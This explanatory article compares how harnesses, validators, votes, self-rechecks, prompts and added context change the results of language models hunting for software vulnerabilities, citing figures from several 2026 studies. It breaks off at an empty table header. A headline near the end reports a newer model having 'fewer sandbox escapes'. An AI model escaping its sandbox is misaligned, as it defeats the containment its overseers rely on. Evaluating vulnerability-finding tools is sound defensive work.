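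The share of candidate bugs that the validator rejected fell from 40% to 11%. Jones credits better notes from the agents that survey each repository, which is plausible, but a more lenient validator would also have lowered the rejection rate. Cloudflare has no codebase with a complete list of known bugs, so it can't measure how many real bugs the validator rejects.

A person can also build the proof. Leano (2026), in *Xint's False Positive Rate*, describes how researchers at the company that sells the Xint scanner try to reproduce its most severe findings, usually in 15 to 20 minutes each:

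| Software scanned | Most severe findings | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Ghostscript | 21 | 4 (19%) |
| Postgres | 27 | 6 (22%) |

The company uses a strict standard, counting every failed reproduction as a false report. However, its figures cover only the most severe findings, which were 17 of the 411 possible flaws reported by the OpenSSL scan. Leano acknowledges that the less severe findings may have a different false-report rate. Testing all 411 at the same speed would take one researcher more than 100 hours.

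### Independent reviewing agents

If the harness can't run a test, it can give the report to an agent that didn't write it. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured how well this works on alerts from conventional static scanners. These alerts are cruder than a model's reports, but in both cases the agent must decide whether a suspected flaw is real.

The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs of which 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 are safe. At least one of four scanners raised an alarm on 1,303 of the safe programs, or 98.3%. One such program appears to put a user's input into a database query, but does so only if 7 × 18 + 106 is at most 200. The result is always 232, so the input never reaches the query. A model answering in a single call assumed the input could reach the query, but an agent with Python calculated the result and correctly dismissed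 the alert.

Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness, reduced the share of safe programs with a false alarm from 98.3% to 6.3%. In a single call with the source file, the same model reduced it only to 23.0%. GPT-5 also did better in SWE-agent than in a single call (14.1% versus 20.4%), but DeepSeek Chat did slightly worse (13.1% versus 11.2%).

The best filter also discarded many real flaws, dismissing 314 (22%) of the 1,411 vulnerable programs Xiong and Zhang gave it. It rarely dismissed flaws in which a user's input reaches a dangerous operation, such as database injections, of which it dismissed only 1%. But it dismissed 77% of the programs with weak encryption and 85% of those with weak hashing, often because it classified the problem as poor practice instead of a vulnerability.

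At these rates, about 93% of the reports that pass the filter would be real on the benchmark, where half the programs are vulnerable. In the illustrative project with 35,000 files, the same filter would keep about 26 of the 33 real reports and 22 of the 350 false ones, so 54% of the reports it kept would be real.

Xiong and Zhang also tested 50 alerts from real Java projects, where the choice of model greatly changed the balance. The table shows results for OpenHands, another open-source harness. The totals differ slightly because some runs didn't finish.

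| Model in OpenHands | False alerts removed | Real flaws discarded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 removed the most false alerts because it rejected almost every alert, including those for two-thirds of the real flaws. The exact rates are uncertain because the samples are small and one researcher assigned nearly all the labels.

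Part of the difference between a single call and an agent comes from working in steps. On 50 further alerts from C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent recognised 21 of 22 false alerts and wrongly dismissed 1 of 28 real ones. In a single call with only the reported file, the model recognised 8 of the 22 false alerts. It still recognised only 8 when Xiong and Zhang included every file the agent had opened in a single call, so having the right files wasn't enough. The agent seems to have gained from looking for a particular fact, reading the answer and deciding what to check next.

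That result probably overstates the benefit for serious flaws, because at least 12 of the 22 false alerts were claims that a variable was unused, which an agent can refute by searching for the variable's name.

A reviewing agent can also stray from the alert it is supposed to check. Xiong and Zhang found 145 safe programs that DeepSeek Chat judged correctly in a single call but wrongly called vulnerable when run in SWE-agent. There, the model looked for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much, and counted them as support for the original alert. Cloudflare guards against this by not letting its validator file its own findings.

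Cloudflare also uses a different model for its later checks, so that they are less likely to repeat the search model's mistakes. This reasoning is sound, since checks that tend to make the same mistakes add little, but Jones doesn't compare this approach with using a new instance of the search model for the checks.

### Votes

Fort's nano-analyzer checks each candidate bug by vote. Over several rounds, the model classifies the candidate as valid, invalid or uncertain, and a different model decides unclear cases. clearbluejar ran this harness on about 50 files, or 20,000 lines, of the FreeBSD code that handles remote requests, including the file with the overflow that Mythos Preview had found. The first run used Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

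The search produced 157 candidates, of which 30 survived three rounds of voting. clearbluejar compared all 30 with the source code and found one real defect, a precision of 3%. The defect was a deadlock in which a function tries to take the same lock twice and waits forever.

The overflow wasn't among the 157 candidates, so no later stage could recover it. Gemma had looked at the right function but reported a nonexistent check that limited the copy to 96 bytes, and so treated the problem as minor.

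The original miss, which at first looked like a limit of the model, was probably bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the search on that one file, Gemma found the overflow in all 17 runs, making the miss one failure in 18 attempts. The harness searches each file separately, so the other files are unlikely to have caused it. Gemma also raised a false alarm once on the patched function, the kind of code on which most of AISLE's models had failed, but then correctly cleared it in all six further runs.

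In a second run, with GPT-OSS-20b, the search did report the overflow. The three votes on it were uncertain, valid and uncertain, so the harness dropped it, although the model had explained the bug correctly in the round where it voted "valid". When clearbluejar repeated the vote, the overflow survived in 11 of 14 attempts, so this check would discard it about one time in five. Voting across whole runs discards real flaws in the same way.

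clearbluejar then added a check with a narrower question, using the same model. It had to trace each surviving report back to a place where outside data enters, find the callers, and determine whether an attacker or the kernel itself sets the length in question. It rejected reports about code that never runs or copies that were already limited. This reduced Gemma's 30 reports to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4.

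The reachability check, which tests whether outside data can reach the code, removed at least 24 of the 29 false reports that had passed Gemma's vote. It was evidently more useful than asking three times whether the report was valid.

However, the overflow was not among the five remaining reports, because Gemma's original search never reported it. When clearbluejar gave the filter a separate report of the overflow, the filter kept it all five times. The post doesn't say whether the filter kept the deadlock report. It describes the remaining reports as cases where outside data can reach the code but a limit applies, so the final list may have contained no real bugs.

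Five reports are easy to review, but they came from only 50 files. At the same rate, 35,000 files would leave 3,500 reports. The number for a whole kernel would probably be lower, because code that handles remote requests is flagged more often than most code, but a small model's reports would still need further checks at that scale.

### A model rechecking its own reports

The check that takes the least compute is to ask the model that reported a bug to reassess whether the bug is real. DeepSec does this in a separate session. The model has to trace the data from its entry point, describe a concrete attack and name any protection that would stop it, without running the code.

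Galea Curmi and Wilde examined 1,232 reports that 12 models had explicitly rejected in this step over two runs each. They put the reports through a later review, in which a model from a different family read each new finding and a proof of concept had to confirm it. The review classified 680 of the reports (55%) as real, 541 as false and 11 as uncertain.

The actual loss was much smaller, because several reports can describe the same flaw. If a model reports the missing invoice check twice and rejects only one of the reports, the flaw is still on the list. If each flaw is counted once for every run that found it, the models kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and lost 455, or about 10%. These totals include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

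When most reports are real, a filter that rejects only a tenth of the real ones can still be wrong in most of its rejections. Suppose 850 of 1,000 reports are real, and a model rejects 10% of the real ones and 40% of the false ones. It then rejects 85 real reports and 60 false ones. In the project with 35,000 files, where false reports outnumbered real ones by ten to one, a filter with the same rates would have rejected about 3 real reports and 140 false ones.

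The losses varied widely between models:

| Model | Reports not kept | Later judged real | Share of its real flaws kept | False-report rate for security flaws after the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 6 | 98% | 5.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 97% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 109 | 65 | 93% | 15.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 184 | 108 | 87% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 209 | 86 | 79% | 30.1% |
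| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 100 | 66 | 77% | 5.5% |

The final lists from GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 were almost equally free of false reports, but the DeepSeek model had discarded 23% of the real flaws it found, while GPT-5.6 Sol had discarded less than 2%. An operator who looked only at the final reports couldn't have seen this difference.

All nine of the reports that Grok 4.6's self-check removed were real. It is safer to use a self-check to decide which reports to examine first, and to keep the rejected ones for a stronger test. When Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed the rejected reports, they confirmed 27 findings that weren't yet on their list.

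### Where false reports come from

A filter works best when it targets the mistakes the search makes. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, first published in January 2026 and since updated with newer models, classified these mistakes across 24 active open-source projects and parts of projects. The researchers ran five specialised tools built on language models, two general coding agents and four conventional scanners. They searched only for eight types of flaw, such as memory leaks, use-after-free errors and command injection.

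The researchers then had OpenAI's Codex judge 6,442 of the warnings, with access to each project's code. It labelled 5,896 of them (92%) as false. When people checked 621 of these labels, they agreed with 94%. To classify the causes of the false warnings, two researchers spent more than 150 hours reading 355 warnings and drew up a list of categories. Codex used the list to assign one main cause to each false warning, and people agreed with 88% of a sample of these assignments.

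| Main cause | False warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tool mistakes a harmless operation for a relevant one | 3,734 | 63% |
| The tool doesn't follow data into other functions or files | 861 | 15% |
| The tool overlooks a protection, such as a check or a later release of memory | 543 | 9% |
| Other causes | 758 | 13% |

The most common mistake occurred in IRIS, a tool that uses a model to list dangerous operations for a conventional scanner. The model listed Java's operation for storing a value in a table, which is usually harmless, so the scanner raised an alarm wherever user input was stored in a table. Claude Code made the second kind of mistake when it reported a memory leak in a Linux function that returned early without releasing some memory, because the function's caller releases that memory.

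The overall shares mostly reflect the tools that produced the most false warnings. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the 5,896, and 88% of those involved a misjudged operation. Claude Code's mistakes were more varied. Of its 103 false warnings, 42% involved a misjudged operation, 19% missing context and 18% an overlooked protection. In another 15%, it followed a path the program can't take. A checking step that reads the callers and looks for protections should therefore help a general agent like Claude Code more than the overall shares suggest.

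### Whether newer models change the picture

The updated study ran each specialised tool with its original model and again with GPT-5.4. The table gives the share of sampled warnings that were false:

| Tool | With its original model | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 97.8% | 78.7% |
| INFERROI | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| RepoAudit | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| KNighter | 81.3% | 95.6% |
| LLMDFA | 100% | 100% |

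Only IRIS clearly improved with a better model. In the other tools, many steps are predetermined, and a better model can't correct mistakes in them. RepoAudit, for example, starts from a preset list of suspicious operations.

The general agents could choose what to read, and they did better. Codex with GPT-5.4 reported 44 warnings, of which 9 (20%) were false. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 reported 131, of which 103 (79%) were false. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* attributes the difference partly to Codex making more tool calls per reported warning (32, against 21 for Claude Code). But Codex also judged its own warnings, and it may have accepted too many of them as real. The manual checks reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

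Galea Curmi and Wilde tested more recent models. After the models rechecked their own reports, false-report rates for security flaws ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. In Semgrep's 2025 test of coding agents, more than 80% of the reports were wrong. The two studies used different applications and reviewers, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress.

A newer model's false-report rate can also improve partly because the model reports less. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 26.3% in version 0423 to 5.5% in version 0813, but confirmed security flaws per run also fell, from 69 to 50.

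The low rates of false reports in this study are partly due to how many flaws the code had. DeepSec had selected about 150 files for the models to examine, and they found 265 security flaws in the project, nearly two per selected file. In the illustrative project, only one file in 700 had a bug. On code with so few bugs, a model that made as many mistakes per file would find far fewer real flaws, and most of its reports could again be false.

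## How much does a better harness improve the same model?

Measuring what a harness adds requires keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it. Galea Curmi and Wilde did this in October 2026 with four models. They used the gateway codebase from their 24-configuration study because its flaws weren't public. They concluded that extra context helps weaker models a lot and the strongest model hardly at all. Their figures better fit the simpler conclusion that a more detailed prompt helped all four models and the extra context added little to it.

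### Four models and eight conditions

The models were GPT-5.5, which the researchers treat as the frontier model; Composer-2.5, a strong but cheap model from the coding-tool company Cursor; GLM-5.1, a mid-tier open-weight model; and Gemma 4 31B, a small model. Each model worked through the code twice in each of eight conditions, for 64 runs in total. The conditions differed only in the text that the model received in DeepSec's investigation stage. The file selection and the stage in which a model rechecks its own reports stayed the same.

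The minimal prompt is a few sentences of instructions to review source code for vulnerabilities without running anything, and to skip generated files. The engineered prompt, DeepSec's normal one, includes an instruction to think like an attacker, a severity scale, a table of about 27 kinds of flaw, and a list of ways permission checks go wrong. It also lists protections to look for before reporting anything.

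The other six conditions add facts about the project to the engineered prompt. The researchers chose one of them beforehand as their main test. It adds a call graph built by CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, and marks where requests enter and where outside data might reach a risky operation, such as fetching a web address. Another condition uses a call graph from a different tool, Trailmark. The other four supply hints about data flow without a graph; the project's documentation and configuration files; all of these together; or a small piece of the graph with a tool for looking up more.

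The table gives averages of two runs:

| Model | Condition | Confirmed security flaws | False-report rate | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Minimal prompt | 80.0 | 10.0% | $99.70 |
| | Engineered prompt | 86.5 | 6.5% | $108.20 |
| | Engineered prompt and CodeQL graph | 80.0 | 5.3% | $107.30 |
| Composer-2.5 | Minimal prompt | 72.5 | 18.4% | $6.40 |
| | Engineered prompt | 91.5 | 11.2% | $19.90 |
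| | Engineered prompt and CodeQL graph | 87.0 | 18.3% | $5.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | Minimal prompt | 30.5 | 13.3% | $13.30 |
| | Engineered prompt | 71.5 | 28.4% | $70.80 |
| | Engineered prompt and CodeQL graph | 42.0 | 29.4% | $24.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Minimal prompt | 13.0 | 32.3% | $0.12 |
| | Engineered prompt | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.22 |
| | Engineered prompt and CodeQL graph | 25.5 | 32.9% | $0.25 |

### Context or prompt?

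The headline result compares the minimal prompt with the CodeQL condition. With CodeQL, confirmed flaws rose by 12.5 for Gemma (96%), 11.5 for GLM-5.1 (38%) and 14.5 for Composer (20%), and didn't change for GPT-5.5. For the three weaker models, the increases were similar in number, and the percentages differ mainly because the stronger of the three started from higher counts.

GPT-5.5 still gained nothing, even though the code had at least 265 flaws and an average run found only 80.

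A larger problem is that the main comparison changes the prompt and the context together, as Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge in their limitations. The engineered prompt alone raised every model's count of flaws, by 6.5 for GPT-5.5, 19 for Composer, 41 for GLM-5.1 and 8 for Gemma. Adding the CodeQL graph to that prompt raised Gemma's count by another 4.5 but lowered the counts of the other three models.

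GLM-5.1's jump from 30.5 flaws to 71.5 is the largest effect in the experiment, but each run also cost more than five times as much. For the same money, an operator could have run the minimal prompt five times and pooled the results. Galea Curmi and Wilde didn't test this, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the instructions and how much from the extra work they prompted. The false-report rate also doubled, which on the larger total means about 28 false or unresolved reports per run instead of 5.

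The costs are another reason to doubt that the graph made GLM-5.1 find 29.5 fewer flaws. All six context conditions add text to the engineered prompt, yet GLM-5.1's runs in them cost only $13 to $24, against $71 for the engineered prompt alone. Composer's cost $5 to $7, against $20. A longer prompt should cost more unless the agent does much less work afterwards. The engineered-prompt runs came from the 24-configuration study and the others from the context experiment, so something besides the added text may have differed.

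Differences in how costs were measured may explain part of the oddity. The costs for GLM-5.1 and Gemma are what the provider charged, while those for GPT-5.5 and Composer, which ran on subscriptions, are estimates from token counts or from the agent software. None of these costs include the later review by other models or the proofs of concept.

GPT-5.5 and Gemma cost about the same with and without the CodeQL graph, so their results are easier to interpret. Gemma improved slightly but fairly consistently, from 19 and 23 flaws in its two runs with the engineered prompt to 26 and 25 with the graph. GPT-5.5's results varied more between runs than between conditions. With the minimal prompt alone, it found 88 flaws in one run and 72 in the other. Its best average, 91.0, came with Trailmark's call graph, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a graph can help a strong model. But the highest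 of several noisy averages is often high partly by luck.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tried the CodeQL graph on CyberGym, a collection of known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They gave each model 21 files that contained one of these flaws, without describing it. Compared with DeepSec's ordinary set-up, the graph raised Composer's score from 17 to 19, GPT-5.5's from 14 to 15, GLM-5.1's from 8 to 10 and Gemma's from 4 to 5. The gains suggest that a call graph can help in other languages, but one or two extra cases per model are weak evidence, and the models may have seen these published flaws in training. The strongest models gained about as much as the weakest, so the test doesn't reproduce the pattern in the main result either.

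### GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses

Differences between whole harnesses can be much larger than differences between prompts. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compares harnesses on how well they find insecure direct object references (IDORs), which are access-control flaws like the one in the invoice example. It reports that IDORs rank fourth on a list of top vulnerability types from HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for bug reports. The benchmark has 275 places in four open-source codebases that people have reviewed and labelled. The reviewers judged 144 to be real flaws, and recall is the share of those 144 that a harness finds.

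Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) reported that the recall of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. The model found 24.7% of the flaws with a guided prompt in a minimal harness, and 72.2%, the highest figure, in Semgrep Multimodal, a harness that Semgrep sells. The 6.5-fold range puts the lowest figure at about 11%. The third harness was probably Codex Security, OpenAI's own auditing product, for which Semgrep reports 11.3% recall on the same labels.

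The baseline already gives the model a fair amount of help. Its guided prompt explains what an IDOR is, what to ignore and how to investigate, and its minimal harness lets the model browse the repository. Semgrep Multimodal improved recall 2.9-fold over this baseline. The rest of the 6.5-fold range comes from the third harness, which did worse than the baseline.

Semgrep has an obvious interest in this result and says so. The comparison may also favour a harness that targets one kind of flaw. Anthropic's Claude Security, which Semgrep tested with Mythos Preview, and Codex Security both look for many kinds of vulnerability. They can miss IDORs because they put effort into finding other flaws, which this benchmark doesn't count. Semgrep also says its results depend so much on the rule for matching reports to labels that it is repeating the tests.

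Semgrep Multimodal's main advantage is that it lists every endpoint, meaning every place where the application accepts a request, before the model starts. It finds the endpoints with ordinary program analysis and passes them to the model one at a time. According to Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), models are good at judging whether a given endpoint is vulnerable, but they overlook up to 90% of endpoints when they explore a repository on their own. In the web shop, the harness would give the model the invoice page even if nothing about it looked suspicious.

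Judging more endpoints also gives the model more chances to be wrong. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026), published a month earlier, gives both precision and recall for Sol. The counts below apply those rates to 144 real flaws:

| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Precision | Recall | Real flaws found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided prompt | 88% | 25% | 36 | 5 |
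| Semgrep Multimodal | 53% | 73% | 105 | 93 |

With the harness, the model found 69 more real flaws and made 88 more false reports. That is a large improvement for a company that can easily check reports, but a volunteer maintainer might prefer the shorter list produced without the harness.

In the same July comparison, recall rose by a third for Kimi K3 and by half for Claude Opus 4.8, but it more than tripled for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol. So weaker models did not consistently benefit most on this task either.

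The gain also depends on the baseline. In Semgrep's earlier tests, its harness found seven to eight times as many flaws as a prompt alone. By June 2026 the company had improved the comparison prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall, and the harness's advantage for Opus 4.8 fell to 3.5-fold (43.5% against 12.6%). In July, Semgrep reported 32% for the same model in its harness and 21% with a guided prompt, a 1.5-fold difference. It does not explain the change. A single multiplier for this harness therefore means little, even for one model on one kind of flaw.

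An elaborate harness does not always help, either. In June, Opus 4.8 had a recall of 12.2% in Claude Security, about the same as with the guided prompt, but each real flaw cost $72.55 to find instead of $0.77. The price comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude Security, because it counts the cost of the whole scan against one type of flaw, IDORs. The recall comparison is fairer, because the scan was supposed to cover IDORs too.

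Even a complete list of endpoints doesn't help if the model fails to recognise the flaws in them. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) describes tests on the hardest of the four codebases, which has 27 real IDORs. Five models with simple harnesses each scanned it five times, and all missed the same 19. Semgrep's own harness, then using Claude Opus 4.6, found only two of those. In about half of the missed cases, the relevant checks were spread across several steps of handling a request. In the others, the code was much like code the models had judged correctly. For example, they noticed a missing ownership check when users downloaded files but missed the same mistake when users opened documents.

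### Supplying the project's own rules

Some flaws are hard to recognise from the faulty function alone because the rule it breaks appears only elsewhere in the code. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes one in libvirt, a tool for managing virtual machines. A function let callers change how long the program waits for a virtual machine to reply. Callers with read-only access shouldn't have been able to change anything, and similar functions rejected them first. This one didn't, so a read-only user could set the wait to zero and disrupt the service.

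Antaeus is a harness for finding such flaws in C and C++ projects. It first uses keywords to remove functions with no apparent connection to security, then describes each remaining function by only its name and the functions it calls. An agent ranks these descriptions. Across the 35 test projects, this cut nearly 187,000 candidate functions to about 6,100 without losing any that contained a known flaw.

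The harness then gives the model each remaining function, along with nearby code, such as the functions it calls and the constants it uses, and a set of notes on the whole project. An agent writes these notes once, covering what the program is for, who uses it, what it should protect, what information it gives out, and where trusted and untrusted parts meet. For each sensitive operation in the function, the model has to list the conditions that would make it safe and state whether the code meets them.

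A model that does this will often report a check as missing when the project never uses it. Antaeus therefore looks at similar operations in the same project. If the model flagged most of them too, Antaeus treats the missing check as intentional and drops the report. This removed a quarter of the false reports and no known flaws. It could, however, drop reports of real flaws in a project where every page lacks the same necessary check, as in the web shop that never checks who owns anything.

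Each of the 35 projects contained one known logic flaw, and the researchers ran every set-up three times. This table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.7:

| Set-up | Flaws found in at least one run | Average found per run | False reports per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus | 20 of 35 | 17.3 | 1,732 |
| Agent with Antaeus's ranked list | 13 of 35 | 6.3 | 1,060 |
| Each function without context | 9 of 35 | 7.3 | 2,009 |
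| Agent exploring freely | 5 of 35 | 2.3 | 410 |

The gap between Antaeus and the agents is wider in a single run than in the totals, because Antaeus found mostly the same flaws each time, while the agents' successes were less repeatable. With GPT-5.4, Antaeus found 14 flaws. The model found 8 when it was given functions without context, and an agent built on it found none, even with the ranked list.

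The freely exploring Opus 4.7 agent may have done poorly because an entire run failed. In 28 of the 35 projects, at least one of its three runs produced no false reports, although the other runs usually produced plenty. The agent with the ranked list shows no such pattern, so the 13 flaws it found are a fairer standard for comparison.

Context made much of the difference. Antaeus found 20 flaws with both the nearby code and the project notes, 13 without the nearby code, and 11 without the notes. It found the libvirt flaw only with the notes. By contrast, a call graph added little for most models in the CodeQL experiment. A call graph shows that a read-only caller can reach a function, but Antaeus's notes help the model work out that read-only callers exist and what the program should protect from them.

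Antaeus reported about 50 false findings per project in each run, far more than the agents did. That is an upper limit, because Armillotta and colleagues counted every report that didn't match the known flaw as false, and some may describe real flaws that nobody has confirmed. A reviewer has to read about 100 reports for each real flaw if all the unmatched reports are false, or about 37 if 30 of them in each run describe real flaws.

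The whole test cost about $530 with Antaeus, $290 with the free agent and $40 with functions alone. Antaeus found 11 more flaws than functions alone, at an added cost of about $45 per flaw, not counting the cost of reading the false reports.

### Instructions written by the agents themselves

People designed the prompts and stages in all of these harnesses. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write their own instructions. Its system, EvoHunt, starts with an empty set of instructions, called a playbook, and does not change the model or the software that runs it.

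One agent audits projects with known flaws. Another compares its reports with the published descriptions of those flaws, which the first agent can't see. A third revises the playbook, with orders to write general advice instead of memorising particular projects. The old and new versions then audit the same new batch of cases, and the better one becomes the basis for the next revision. The system learned from 813 vulnerabilities published from 2023 to 2025, at a total cost of about $1,400. Wang and colleagues then tested the finished playbooks on 371 published in the first four months of 2026:

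| Model | Playbook | Known flaws found, of 371 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 23 |
| GLM-5.1 | None | 36 |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GPT-5.4 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GLM-5.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GPT-5.4 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GLM-5.1 | 17 |

The Qwen models are smaller and did not help write the playbooks they received. They also got a short supplement, developed on the training cases, that addressed their trouble following the instructions. Their improvement shows that some of what a stronger agent learns about auditing can be written down and reused. But even the better of the two found only 24 flaws, while GLM-5.1 found 36 without a playbook.

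The low totals partly reflect strict scoring. A report counted only if it described the one flaw the researchers had chosen for that project, so finding a different real flaw earned no credit. GPT-5.4 also judged all the reports, including its own.

The two playbooks contain nearly opposite instructions. GLM-5.1's is 2,177 lines long and repeats the instruction not to stop. After finding one flaw, the agent must go on to look for the other kinds, and near the end it must make extra passes for particular kinds. GPT-5.4's playbook limits an audit to three to six groups of components at a time and requires strong proof. With it, all 23 of GPT-5.4's matching reports demonstrated the full harm, compared with 4 of 6 without it.

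The stricter playbook also reduced false reports from GPT-5.4, but not from GLM-5.1. The researchers checked by hand a sample of serious findings that didn't match the chosen flaws. For GPT-5.4, 29% were false without the playbook and none of 25 were false with it, although with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 11%. GLM-5.1's rate stayed at about 45%.

Both Qwen models did better with the playbook that told them to keep going. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4's version leaves too much to the agent's judgement, such as which parts of a project to drop, and that weaker models need explicit steps. This fits PROBE, where most of the improvement came from making an agent look at every file. It may also help explain why GLM-5.1 improved so much with DeepSec's engineered prompt. The prompt's long table of flaws gives an agent more to check before it can finish, which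 would raise both the number of findings and the cost.

GPT-5.4 improved by too much to attribute to chance, and so did the Qwen models when they used GLM-5.1's playbook. GLM-5.1's own gain of six flaws is less certain because Wang and colleagues produced each playbook only once. In roughly 2–7% of cases, an agent found the flaw without a playbook but missed it with one. The researchers think the instructions had directed the agent's attention elsewhere.

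### When extra context gets in the way

Galea Curmi and Wilde offer a similar explanation for why GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the CodeQL graph. A strong model can work out which functions call which, so the graph may only make the prompt longer. Weaker models tended to stop after a shallow review and could benefit from the graph. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it because no condition added the same amount of irrelevant text. The researchers leave that test for later work.

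The documentation condition added text from the project's documents and configuration files, but no call graph. GPT-5.5 found 84 flaws with this text, compared with 86.5 without it, a difference well within its normal variation. Gemma found 17.5 instead of 21. If unneeded text distracts these models, the effect is small at this length. Antaeus's project notes helped far more, probably because an agent had picked out what mattered for security instead of copying passages from the documents.

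A harness could avoid the problem by letting the model request facts as it needs them. When given a lookup tool, GPT-5.5 used it for all 70 groups of files and GLM-5.1 used it for 55 of 70. Gemma, the model that gained most from having the CodeQL graph in its prompt, used the tool for only 6 of 64 groups and often called it incorrectly. It found 17 flaws with the tool available, compared with 23 when Trailmark's graph was in the prompt. A weak model may fail to identify which facts it is missing, so it will not get them from a harness that provides facts only on request.

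GPT-5.5 queried the tool every time but found fewer flaws with it than with the full graph (77.5 versus 91.0). The lookups may have taken effort away from the search, and the model no longer had an overview from the start. The graph came from the same source in both conditions, so how the harness delivered the facts may have mattered as well as the facts themselves.

Added context can also change which flaws a model finds without changing how many. With call graphs, the models reported fewer cases of passwords and keys written to log files, and more cases where an outsider could make the server send requests to an address of their choice. Running the same model once with a call graph and once without might cover more flaws than two identical runs, even if the call graph doesn't increase the number the model finds in a single run.

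## How much does a stronger model improve results in the same harness?

Other experiments keep the harness fixed and change the model. In Anthropic's tests on heavily fuzzed software, one new model caused more than twice as many crashes as the models before it. In tests on web applications, however, cheap models often beat expensive ones, and some models rank high on one benchmark and low on another.

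### Crashes in heavily fuzzed software

Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests each project through entry points, which are small functions that pass an input to one part of the program. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand of these projects. Each model gets one run per entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues published these counts in April 2026:

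| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 250–275 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | about 250–275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

The older models each caused a crash at just under 4% of the entry points, and Mythos Preview did so at about 8.5%. These figures assume that the counts for tiers 1 and 2 don't overlap. If they do, Mythos Preview's rate is three to four times that of the older models. Either way, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. But Opus 4.6 did no better than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

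Only the lower tiers measure how well a model finds flaws. Epoch AI warns that exploiting a flaw, which the upper tiers measure, is a separate skill. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which every model used the same harness and received known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. All the models could trigger the flaws, and they differed only in how far they got afterwards.

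Anthropic's later models show the same split. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model's test results, Anthropic reports scores on a smaller set of about 830 entry points from 228 projects:

| Model | Caused a memory-safety crash | Reached the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

These percentages can't be compared with the 8.5% from April, because Anthropic chose entry points for which it already had an input that caused a crash. The three models find flaws at nearly the same rate. With one run per entry point, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two percentage points. The models may have reached the limit of what this test can measure, since each succeeds on about four-fifths of it. Anthropic has also dropped CyberGym, the collection of known C and C++ vulnerabilities, from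 its system cards because its models had saturated it.

The newest models seem to have improved again. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 better at discovering vulnerabilities. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges that used real software and hardware with no planted flaws, though most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved. Some challenges require finding a new flaw and others require using a known one, so the gain isn't purely in discovery.

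Customers may not get the model they think they are testing. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model as Mythos with added safeguards. When the safeguards flagged a request to Fable 5.1, most of Anthropic's products sent it to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The safeguards flagged all the cyber evaluations in the system card, so a benchmark of Fable 5.1 on those tasks through those products would have measured Opus 4.8. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, so the switch to Opus 4.8 should affect ordinary audits less.

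### Twenty-four configurations in DeepSec

Galea Curmi and Wilde compared far more models, all with DeepSec's engineered prompt on the same gateway codebase. Inside DeepSec, each model also needs an agent program, such as Codex or Claude Code, to run its loop of tool calls. The table gives averages of two runs, with costs per run calculated from the published cost per flaw.

| Model | Agent program | Confirmed security flaws | False-report rate | Cost per run |
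|---|---|---|---|---|
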